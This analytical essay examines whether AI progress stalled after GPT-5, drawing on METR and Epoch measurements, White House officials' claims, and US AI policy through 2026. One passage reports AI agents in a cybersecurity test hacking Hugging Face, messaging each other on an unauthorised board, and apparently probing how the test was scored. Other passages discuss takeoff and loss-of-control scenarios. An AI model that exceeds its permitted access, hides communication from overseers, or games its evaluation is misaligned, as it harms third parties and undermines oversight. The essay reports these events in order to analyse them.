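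In October 2026, the statistician William Fithian raised another objection to METR's curve, which assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-analysed the results of 26 models. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

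More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell within the easy range, compared with only about a quarter of those between GPT-3 and GPT-4. METR's horizons therefore probably overstate GPT-5's gain in that comparison, and progress could have slowed modestly between the two steps without the horizons showing it. But progress did not stop, since GPT-5 was far beyond 30 minutes by either of METR's measurements, and every later gain is also in the harder range.

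### The evidence for a slowdown

The case for a slowdown was strongest on pretraining. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. Each earlier numbered model had used far more than the one before. OpenAI apparently saw better uses for its chips than another big increase in pretraining, as Marcus and Newport had argued.

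That part of their case still holds. But a model that does better than its predecessors with less training compute is also evidence that other ways of improving AI were working. Even pretraining kept improving after 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time.

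METR itself produced some of the best evidence that test scores overstated what AI could do for people. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

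Sixteen people is a small sample, and developers who have worked on a project for years have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do. The trial also ended before GPT-5 came out. Above all, it measured how useful AI was at one moment, and nobody had run the same trial with 2023 models, so it can't show whether progress was slowing. It does show that people who use AI every day can be badly wrong about how much it helps them, which undermines both enthusiastic testimonials and Marcus's impression that companies weren't finding new models more useful.

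METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. By February 2026 it had found that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they expected it to help with. Leaving out those tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. METR thought AI was probably saving developers time by then, but it considered its estimates unreliable.

Another METR study, which Transformer quoted in the week after GPT-5's release, helps explain how good test scores could coexist with slow work. AI agents often wrote code that worked but a project could not use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's automatic scoring would pass such code, but a developer would still have to fix it.

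Ordinary users had their own reason to see a slowdown. Obsolete argues that the biggest advances of 2024 and 2025 came in technical fields such as programming and mathematics, where most people can't see them. Earlier advances had been obvious to anyone, such as the change from the original GPT-3, which could barely follow instructions, to models that could. By 2025, someone who wanted help with an email already had a model that could write one, so a better model added little. For that person progress really had slowed, regardless of how models did on METR's tasks. But AI could still have been getting closer to automating research or causing serious harm, since those depend on technical abilities that most users never test.

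### What happened after GPT-5

OpenAI's models improved faster after GPT-5's release in August 2025 than before it, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that saturation of any single test matters less. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167. The increase was 24 points in the 29 months before GPT-5, or about 10 points a year, and 17 points in the 13 months after it, or about 16 points a year.

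Those two rates exaggerate the change after GPT-5, because progress had sped up before its release. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dates the speedup to about April 2024 and puts the rate since then at about 15 points a year. On this index, progress looks about as fast in the year after GPT-5 as in the year before, which is enough to reject a plateau but doesn't show further acceleration.

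METR's time horizons also kept growing:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |

The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the March correction, which lowers GPT-5's to about three hours. From that corrected value to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew fourfold in six months, doubling every three months. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

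She was right not to, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left METR able to estimate a rough lower bound for its time horizon but not an upper one. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. In March, METR (2026) tested how much its own choices affected its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7. Fitting other reasonable curves cut it by as much as 35%, and correcting for errors in the estimated human completion times might cut it by a further 30% or so. The task set contained only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

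Even so, these problems mainly make it uncertain whether progress sped up. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, and GPT-5's was three hours, horizons still doubled about every seven months, in line with the old trend. For progress to have plateaued, METR would need to have overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon and underestimated GPT-5's by much more than that.

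*WeirdML Time Horizons* used an independent benchmark with a different kind of task and found a similar trend. Time horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. Language models estimated how long a person would take on the tasks, so the result adds some support to METR's trend but is not an exact check on it.

By May 2026 METR's test had the same problem as HumanEval. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that it could no longer measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Any bunching of points near the top of the chart after that would have reflected the limit of the tasks. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in its February progress report that it would need longer tasks.

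METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying models the company had not released, and published its results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR's broader estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.3 to 3 times and applied only to abilities that are easy to measure. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that.

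The finding depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of this period, so the industry as a whole may not have sped up as much as Anthropic did. It is therefore uncertain whether the pace doubled across all AI companies, but progress at Anthropic clearly did not stop.

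Newport's suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while was wrong, and this was fairly clear within six months. By November 2026 the progress was visible outside benchmarks too. Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Futurism's subheading that progress was "slowing down to a crawl" now looks wrong. Marcus's claim of a wall, which he defined as real progress on some dimensions and none on others, is harder to refute, because mathematics and programming are where one would expect the progress to be.

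### Tests and real work

Marcus had already objected to METR's chart in the spring of 2025. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the original technical report and the care that had gone into the tasks. But he thought it was a mistake to measure how hard a task is for AI by how long it takes a person, and he complained that people were drawing conclusions about all cognitive work from a set of software problems. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, added that METR had timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks were unlike real jobs. The tasks rarely punish mistakes or require careful use of limited resources, and they never involve working with anyone else.

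METR accepts much of this. It had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks graded it. But Witkin goes too far when he writes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. Unrealistic tasks can greatly overstate what AI can do in an office and still correctly show that one model is much better than another. For rising scores to hide a plateau, the gap between performance on tests and at real work would have had to widen as fast as the scores rose.

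Late in 2026, researchers began to test whether that was happening. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its old ones, along with open-ended tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from a report in MIT Technology Review.

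A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but it can't easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and the answer may take months to emerge. Newport's doubts about post-training fit this pattern well. Companies found a method that works very well where answers can be checked, but nobody yet knows how far it will extend to other tasks.

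The writer Ramez Naam thinks it carries over badly. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's first data on its agents' success at real research tasks as flat. By November OpenAI had extended that data and Google had published some of its own. Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap was expected, since METR's times come from people new to a project and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the unexpected part of the gap is growing.

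OpenAI drew a more optimistic conclusion from its data. Its *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, and they vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

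Naam and OpenAI can both be right, because they describe different parts of the curve. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's four percentages, with a midpoint for each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend but at a much lower level. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points for each month are too few for an exact estimate, and the 80% figures require extrapolating the curve well below two hours. But the pattern is consistent with agents getting much better at long tasks while still failing unpredictably at short ones.

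Reliability matters most to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking the result, and for them Naam's reading is the better guide. A company that can run many attempts and keep the good ones benefits much more from the rising success on long tasks. Newport was therefore right to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of usefulness, but wrong to expect usefulness to stay the same. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, agents' failure rate fell from about 75% to about 50% in seven months.

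## What did White House officials argue, and does the argument hold?

Evidence that AI kept improving does not by itself refute the White House's argument, because David Sacks never claimed that AI had stopped improving. Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August 2025, two days after the launch of GPT-5, he posted about 600 words on X, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He praised the "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" at the leading companies, and based his case against the "Doomer narratives" on how close those companies were to one another. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further in the weeks after GPT-5 and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

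### Sacks's argument

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the whole post. Sacks's main argument runs as follows:

1. The warnings predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence".
2. If a company had achieved a rapid takeoff, its rivals could not keep overtaking it.
3. In fact the leading models score about the same on benchmarks, companies keep leapfrogging one another, and models are specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics and personality.
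4. Therefore the warnings were wrong.

Sacks called this a "Goldilocks" situation and gave several reasons to welcome it. Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, which he thought would help the United States win the AI race. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" and no single dominant AGI. Sacks said that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. He expected startups to build specialised applications on top of general models, so no superintelligence would capture all the value. People would still have to direct AI and check its work, and he concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

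He himself feared that a company with a monopoly on AI would help the government censor and control people. Competition would make this less likely, because a government would find it harder to recruit five rivals than one monopolist. This part of the post is persuasive whether or not the forecasters were wrong about takeoff.

Sacks also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Both caveats are sensible, but they conflict with his verdict. If one company could still pull far ahead, nobody has yet shown that those who warned of it were wrong.

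Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, endorsed the post. He was "quite pleased with GPT-5" and thought it counted against the extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. Both men thought AI was improving at an ordinary pace, without the sudden leap that a rapid takeoff would involve, so neither was claiming that it had plateaued.

### What close competition shows

Companies kept overtaking one another, which shows that none of them had achieved a rapid takeoff by August 2025. But hardly anyone had predicted that one would by then. Even *AI 2027*, the scenario that best fits Sacks's description, puts the takeoff in 2027, so his argument has the same flaw as El Louadi's.

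Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), compared such claims to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a growing risk of war between the great powers had been a fever dream. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone knows that the war came, and plenty of warnings turn out to be false alarms. But his logic holds for those too, because nobody can tell that a warning was false until the period it covers is over.

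Even if competition is close now, one company could also get far ahead in a later takeoff. *AI 2027* itself puts the leading company's rivals only three to nine months behind. A lead of a few months matters much more when progress is fast than when it is slow.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and the time horizons of both companies' models double every six months. A's horizon is then about 1.4 times B's, and customers would call the two companies close competitors. Now suppose both companies automate their research and horizons start to double every two weeks. Horizons would double six and a half times in three months, so the same lead would make A's horizon about 90 times B's.

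Sacks could fairly reply that frequent leapfrogging suggests leads shorter than three months. With a two-week lead, A's horizon would be only twice B's, even at the faster pace. Rivals might also copy A's methods or hire its staff. The close competition of 2025 is therefore some evidence against a future in which one company dominates. It is much weaker evidence against a rapid takeoff, because several companies could take off at nearly the same time.

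Sacks could compare only the models that companies had released. Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that a company with an exceptional model for coding and research might prefer not to release it, since competitors could use it for their own research. In 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only as a preview to about 50 companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Public rankings therefore became a less reliable guide to how far ahead the leading company was.

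Axios cautioned that the search engine market seemed to have established leaders until Google overtook them. The example supports Sacks's belief that today's leading AI companies could be overtaken. It offers less support for his hope that competition will last, since Google ended up with most of the market.

### Do the warnings need a single leader?

Sacks fairly described one kind of warning, in which a single AI system escapes everyone's control and overpowers the rest of the world. But he treated it as the only kind, and in other warnings competition is part of the danger. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the race with a Chinese rival leads to disaster. Five American companies in close competition would each face similar pressure not to slow down.

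A stronger version of Sacks's argument appeared in 2026 in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira's debate with Prakash Narayanan, who comments on AI on X and co-hosts a show about it. Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year, but puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that AI is "a multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one system from taking control of the future.

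A burst of self-improvement would refute Sacks's argument but not Narayanan's, which doesn't depend on progress being slow. Sacks's certainty is much harder to defend. A balance of power protects people only if they control the AI systems on each side. If companies train their models by similar methods, the models could all have similar flaws, and five of them would then be little safer than one.

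*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe with no dominant AI and no sudden takeoff. In this scenario, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that are good at hitting measurable targets, such as profits or reported satisfaction. The targets gradually drift from what people want, and by the time this is obvious, people can no longer correct it. One can doubt that this would happen, but clustered benchmark scores are not evidence against it.

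### Jobs and human control

Sacks borrowed Srinivasan's phrase "middle-to-middle" to say that a person has to start each AI task with the right instructions and context, and check the result at the end. That was a fair description of most AI use in August 2025, and much of it was still true a year later. PYMNTS, in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* (2026), summarised its own survey of firms that make, sell or build things. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction companies let AI agents look up information but not act on it. No company surveyed gave agents full autonomy.

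The survey measures what managers permit, which depends on trust and liability as well as ability. Researchers have tried to measure ability more directly with simulated vending machine businesses, and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes these experiments and calls the gap between clean tasks and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Sacks assumed the gap would last, but nobody had good evidence about how long it would.

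He also wrote that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", which means that people, not models, decide what the models should achieve. But models can pursue a task that people give them in a way no one asked for, and this is what most AI safety advocates worry about. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that agents which should have been isolated had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

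The early evidence on jobs was thin on both sides. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, contrasted Sacks's optimism with a survey by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which recorded a 140% spike in layoffs in July 2025. Employers connected nearly half of those layoffs to AI and "technological updates". One month of announcements is weak evidence of a trend, and "technological updates" could cover almost any change in technology. Lichtenberg also cited Federal Reserve economists whose forecast was much closer to Sacks's view than to an apocalypse. They thought a significant rise in productivity was most likely, though they warned that it might fade as AI became widespread.

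Even the hosts of Sacks's own podcast, *All-In*, disagreed about this. Jason Calacanis predicted that robots would replace all of Amazon's factory workers and drivers before 2030. When someone offered to bet against him, he said it would be reality in 2035. Mowshowitz thought either version would require AGI and asked whether Sacks would call his co-host's prediction already disproven. The prediction doesn't strictly imply AGI, because narrower machines might do some of those jobs. But it does show that people other than "doomers" expected enormous changes from AI.

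### Krishnan and the meaning of "imminent"

In his post on X, Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He promised to write about the subject separately. Mowshowitz quoted the post on 9 September 2025 together with replies about GPT-5, so Krishnan wrote it between the model's release on 7 August and that date. Mowshowitz complained that the only reason officials had given so far was GPT-5.

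Mowshowitz's main objection was that the meaning of "imminent" shifts during the argument. If it means within six months or a year, GPT-5 is decent evidence against imminent AGI, because it gives some idea of what OpenAI was about to produce. He accepted that Krishnan's view was reasonable in that sense. But he thought officials then made policy as if AGI were decades away. GPT-5 isn't strong enough evidence for that, and the policy question is mostly about the possibility that AGI arrives sometime in between.

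Mowshowitz also had trouble with dates. He accused Marcus of moving the goalposts when Marcus said that AGI "by 2027" now seemed remote. Mowshowitz took the phrase to mean before 2027 began, but a reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied that three leading AI models all interpreted it as by the end of 2027. Either reading gives a deadline that people can check. Krishnan gave no date, so it is hard to say what would have counted as evidence against him.

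The boldest forecast that had not yet failed came from Anthropic. At the end of August 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that companies could probably build what Anthropic calls powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. Mowshowitz expected this to prove too early. But the deadline was still sixteen months away, so GPT-5 could make the forecast less likely but not disprove it.

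Krishnan could have made a better argument from another Anthropic prediction. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Mowshowitz put the figure at about 40% of all new code and 20 to 25% of the code that went into finished products. A commenter objected that Amodei might have been talking only about Anthropic. Whether the prediction missed or was too vague to check, it is a good reason to trust Anthropic's other dates less, and a better one than users' disappointment with another company's product.

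GPT-5 also led some people who took short timelines seriously to revise their views slightly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes a scenario of very fast progress in which a large increase in reinforcement learning could have brought METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by that August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Progress had still sped up somewhat, though without a very large jump. Greenblatt found that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

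Mowshowitz's timelines became modestly longer, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, although he thought GPT-5 was on trend. These views are consistent, because someone who had thought progress might soon rise above the trend should consider that less likely after seeing a model that didn't. Krishnan was right about the direction of the change but greatly exaggerated its size.

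Someone can share Krishnan's doubt that language models will lead to AGI any time soon without concluding, as he did, that the warnings were a harmful distraction. Thane Ruthenis, one of Mowshowitz's commenters, was surer of this doubt than ever after months of using the models for mathematics and coding. Yet Ruthenis's personal guess still gave a chance of about 20% to a group of outcomes in which language models transform the world or even wipe out humanity without ever being generally intelligent. Ruthenis thought that policy should be largely the same in either case.

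### Has AI begun to improve itself?

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt wrote that takeoff speed matters much more than timelines to the case for AI risk. If he is right, Sacks addressed a more important question than Krishnan did, and the evidence from 2026 bears on that question more directly than GPT-5's launch could.

Sacks had contrasted predictions of self-improvement with the ordinary engineering progress he saw in 2025. By November 2026 that contrast was harder to draw. If METR was right to attribute most of Anthropic's speedup to AI's help with the research, AI was doing part of the engineering that improved it in at least one company.

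A speedup is not yet a takeoff. Suppose that capabilities double every six months, and AI's help then makes research twice as fast. Each doubling now takes three months. If later doublings also take three months, progress is faster but steady. In a takeoff, each doubling makes the next one come sooner. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction f of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

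T × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

months, as long as f is less than 1. With T = 6 and f = 0.8, ten doublings take about 27 months, compared with 60 months at a steady pace. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 30 months. In reality shortages of chips or slow experiments would intervene long before that, and they might push f back up to 1 or above.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup can't distinguish between these cases. It shows that the doubling time fell once, but a takeoff requires it to keep falling. The steady rise of Epoch's index since 2024 shows no sign of a self-reinforcing loop across the whole industry. Public scores could miss an early loop inside one company, but they are evidence against a rapid takeoff having already been well under way.

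Researchers also still had plenty to do, since OpenAI's agents failed at about half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. AI can speed up research considerably while people remain the bottleneck, because they have to choose the questions, rescue failed attempts and judge the results. *AI 2027* predicts a rapid takeoff after people are no longer the bottleneck, so the most important part of the scenario remained untested.

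So far this evidence fits Sacks's account of gradual progress better than it fits a runaway leader, but it fits poorly with his conclusion that the warnings had failed. In August 2025 he could cite the absence of self-improvement to support that conclusion. By late 2026 the first step the warnings described had begun, and it was unclear how much further it would go.

### What the two officials said later

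Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Krishnan, at a conference on 17 September 2025, defined winning as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. In his words, "the metric is market share". A country can win that race whether AGI is two years away or fifty. Mowshowitz had already objected in August that officials were using "race" for an ordinary contest over customers, when AI companies were also racing to build AGI. He noted that Sacks had talked about AI in terms of market share long before GPT-5 came out. The model's reception therefore did not lead Sacks to that view, though he may well have believed what he wrote about the model.

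In January 2026 Sacks warned that too much pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). This warning is about the effects of fearing AI. It could be true even if the fears were justified, so it is not evidence that they were unjustified.

Krishnan announced in early June 2026 that he would leave the White House at the end of the month. According to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), he gave no reason but said he intended to help with some of the large challenges AI posed for the country. On 3 July the *Financial Times* published an interview in which he promised that there would be no "FDA for AI", an agency that would license models as the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that it would put "sand in the gears" of progress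 and was "never, never going to happen under President Trump". Only weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Neither man appears to have publicly withdrawn his 2025 claim. Sacks had written that the situation could change, which left him room to do so. Krishnan's argument in the interview was about the burdens of bureaucracy, and he could have made it just as well if he had expected AGI the following year.

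## Did the plateau reading change policy or weaken safety advocates?

Krishnan's case against an "FDA for AI" did not depend on GPT-5, and the same may be true of much of what the administration did. Disappointment with the model could have led officials to make decisions they would otherwise have avoided, given them a new justification for decisions they had already made, or had little effect.

The plateau reading seems to have given the White House a new justification for its existing policy rather than changed that policy. The White House had already chosen its side in the two main disputes, over state AI laws and chip sales to China, before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Safety advocates probably lost standing in Washington for a while, but the evidence comes from a few observers with strong views of their own.

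### The White House's position before GPT-5

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the moratorium. It was also a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

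The moratorium had come close to passing, despite that margin. Mowshowitz explains in *AI #123* that support collapsed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, backed out of a deal she had made over the measure. He thinks party leaders then pushed for near unanimity to hide how divided their senators were.

The vote was not a victory for warnings about AGI either. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic senator who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said that states could fight robocalls and deepfakes and pass laws on self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senators could agree with her without believing that AGI was possible.

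Three weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan. It proposed to cut rules that held AI companies back, steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome regulation, and help other countries buy American AI. In his speech about the plan, Trump called for a federal standard that would override state laws, which is known as preemption. Dean Ball, who left his job as a White House AI adviser that August, said in an interview quoted by Transformer that this did not mean another moratorium. He thought it would be "complete insanity" to protect companies from state law just because they had published a few documents about their models.

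The reversal on chips also came before GPT-5. Nvidia's H20 is much weaker than the company's best chips for training AI models, but it runs finished models well, and running them takes up a growing share of the industry's computing power. The US government had blocked the H20's sale to China earlier in 2025. Nvidia later announced that it was applying to resume sales there and that the government had assured it of licences. Fortune (2025) dates the announcement to late on 14 July, more than three weeks before GPT-5's release and Sacks's post about the model.

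### The August chip deal

Neither Sacks's post of 9 August nor GPT-5 could have led to Trump's reversal on H20 sales, because Nvidia's July announcement came before both. Obsolete wrote that the post "was followed shortly thereafter" by Trump's decision to allow the sales. Trump did confirm them on 11 August, but that wording could easily lead readers to think that the post or GPT-5 caused the reversal.

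The new element in August was that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Transformer relayed reports that the White House's technology policy staff had not vetted the arrangement and that some officials were considering resigning over it. If those reports were right, a judgement about the speed of AI progress can't have shaped the deal much, because nobody had consulted the staff most likely to make that judgement.

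The assurances weren't licences, so the government could still have changed its mind between July and August. GPT-5's poor reception may have made it slightly easier to go ahead. But the deal became public within four days of the launch, which left very little time for a new view of AI to form and change export policy.

The administration loosened its chip policy again in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. By then the public evidence for a plateau was weaker than in August. If belief in a plateau had been driving chip policy, officials would probably have become more cautious as that evidence weakened, though they may not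 have been following the measurements. Huang's lobbying accounts for all three decisions, including the one in July, which the plateau reading can't explain.

### SB 53 and the quarrel with Anthropic

The best evidence that the plateau reading had limited effect comes from California. On 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses the concerns of AI safety advocates. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier, when AI's momentum seemed less in doubt.

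Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 despite industry lobbying. Transformer reported in August that the Consumer Technology Association had urged him to oppose it. OpenAI had suggested that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had already signed a European code of practice.

SB 53 shows that a governor could still take catastrophic risk seriously that autumn, in the state where most of the leading AI companies are based. Advocates may still have lost influence, since the bill was already well advanced when GPT-5 came out and had been written to be milder than the one Newsom vetoed. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in Washington that would have made developers submit their most advanced systems to government evaluation, including for the risk of losing control of them. It did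 not pass, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5 had ended discussion of the subject in Congress.

Two weeks later, on 14 October, Sacks attacked Anthropic directly. Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay about his fear of the systems the company was helping to build, and Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

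Sacks's accusation was about motives, so he could have made it however fast AI was improving. Clark's essay and the signing of SB 53 two weeks earlier, which Anthropic had publicly supported, are more likely to have triggered the quarrel than the release of GPT-5 in August. SB 53 would be a poor way to keep startups out, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

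Sacks had a better point about the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A small company selling nationwide may struggle to keep track of them. But the researcher Steven Adler, whose analysis Mowshowitz quotes, found that about 40% of such bills weren't really about AI. About 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers, so only roughly 6% of the total did. Adler expected at most 40 or so bills a year to matter for frontier AI development, and few of those to become law.

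### The December order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband funding programme. The order was his fallback, because Congress had refused the moratorium in July and Republican leaders had just given up on adding preemption to the annual defence bill.

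Trump had asked for preemption in July, before GPT-5 came out, and the order's threat to withhold federal money from states also came from the July plan. The order itself came four months after GPT-5, so the plateau reading could still have influenced it. Preemption's repeated failure in Congress suggests that disappointment with GPT-5 had not won the White House many votes. This is only a rough test, because many opponents of preemption were worried about children's safety and deepfakes, and a slowdown in AI progress would not have eased those worries.

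The White House then opposed a Republican safety bill in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by state representative Doug Fiefia that resembled SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee had approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill then died in the Senate.

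In this case federal pressure probably did keep safety advocates from getting a law. It is much less clear that the letter was a result of GPT-5, because the administration was already fighting state regulation before the launch. Fiefia defied the White House and still won a Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, although voters may have had many reasons for choosing him.

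### Did safety advocates lose influence in Washington?

The people who thought at the time that the plateau reading was changing policy or weakening safety advocates were mostly on the advocates' side. In an X post quoted by Obsolete, the AI safety advocate Dave Kasten said it was "fascinating" how widely talk of what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure" had already spread in Washington. He added that he didn't think GPT-5 was a failure. Transformer expected policymakers to pick up the story of an AI slowdown, and expected conversations about preparing for transformative AI to "seem less urgent".

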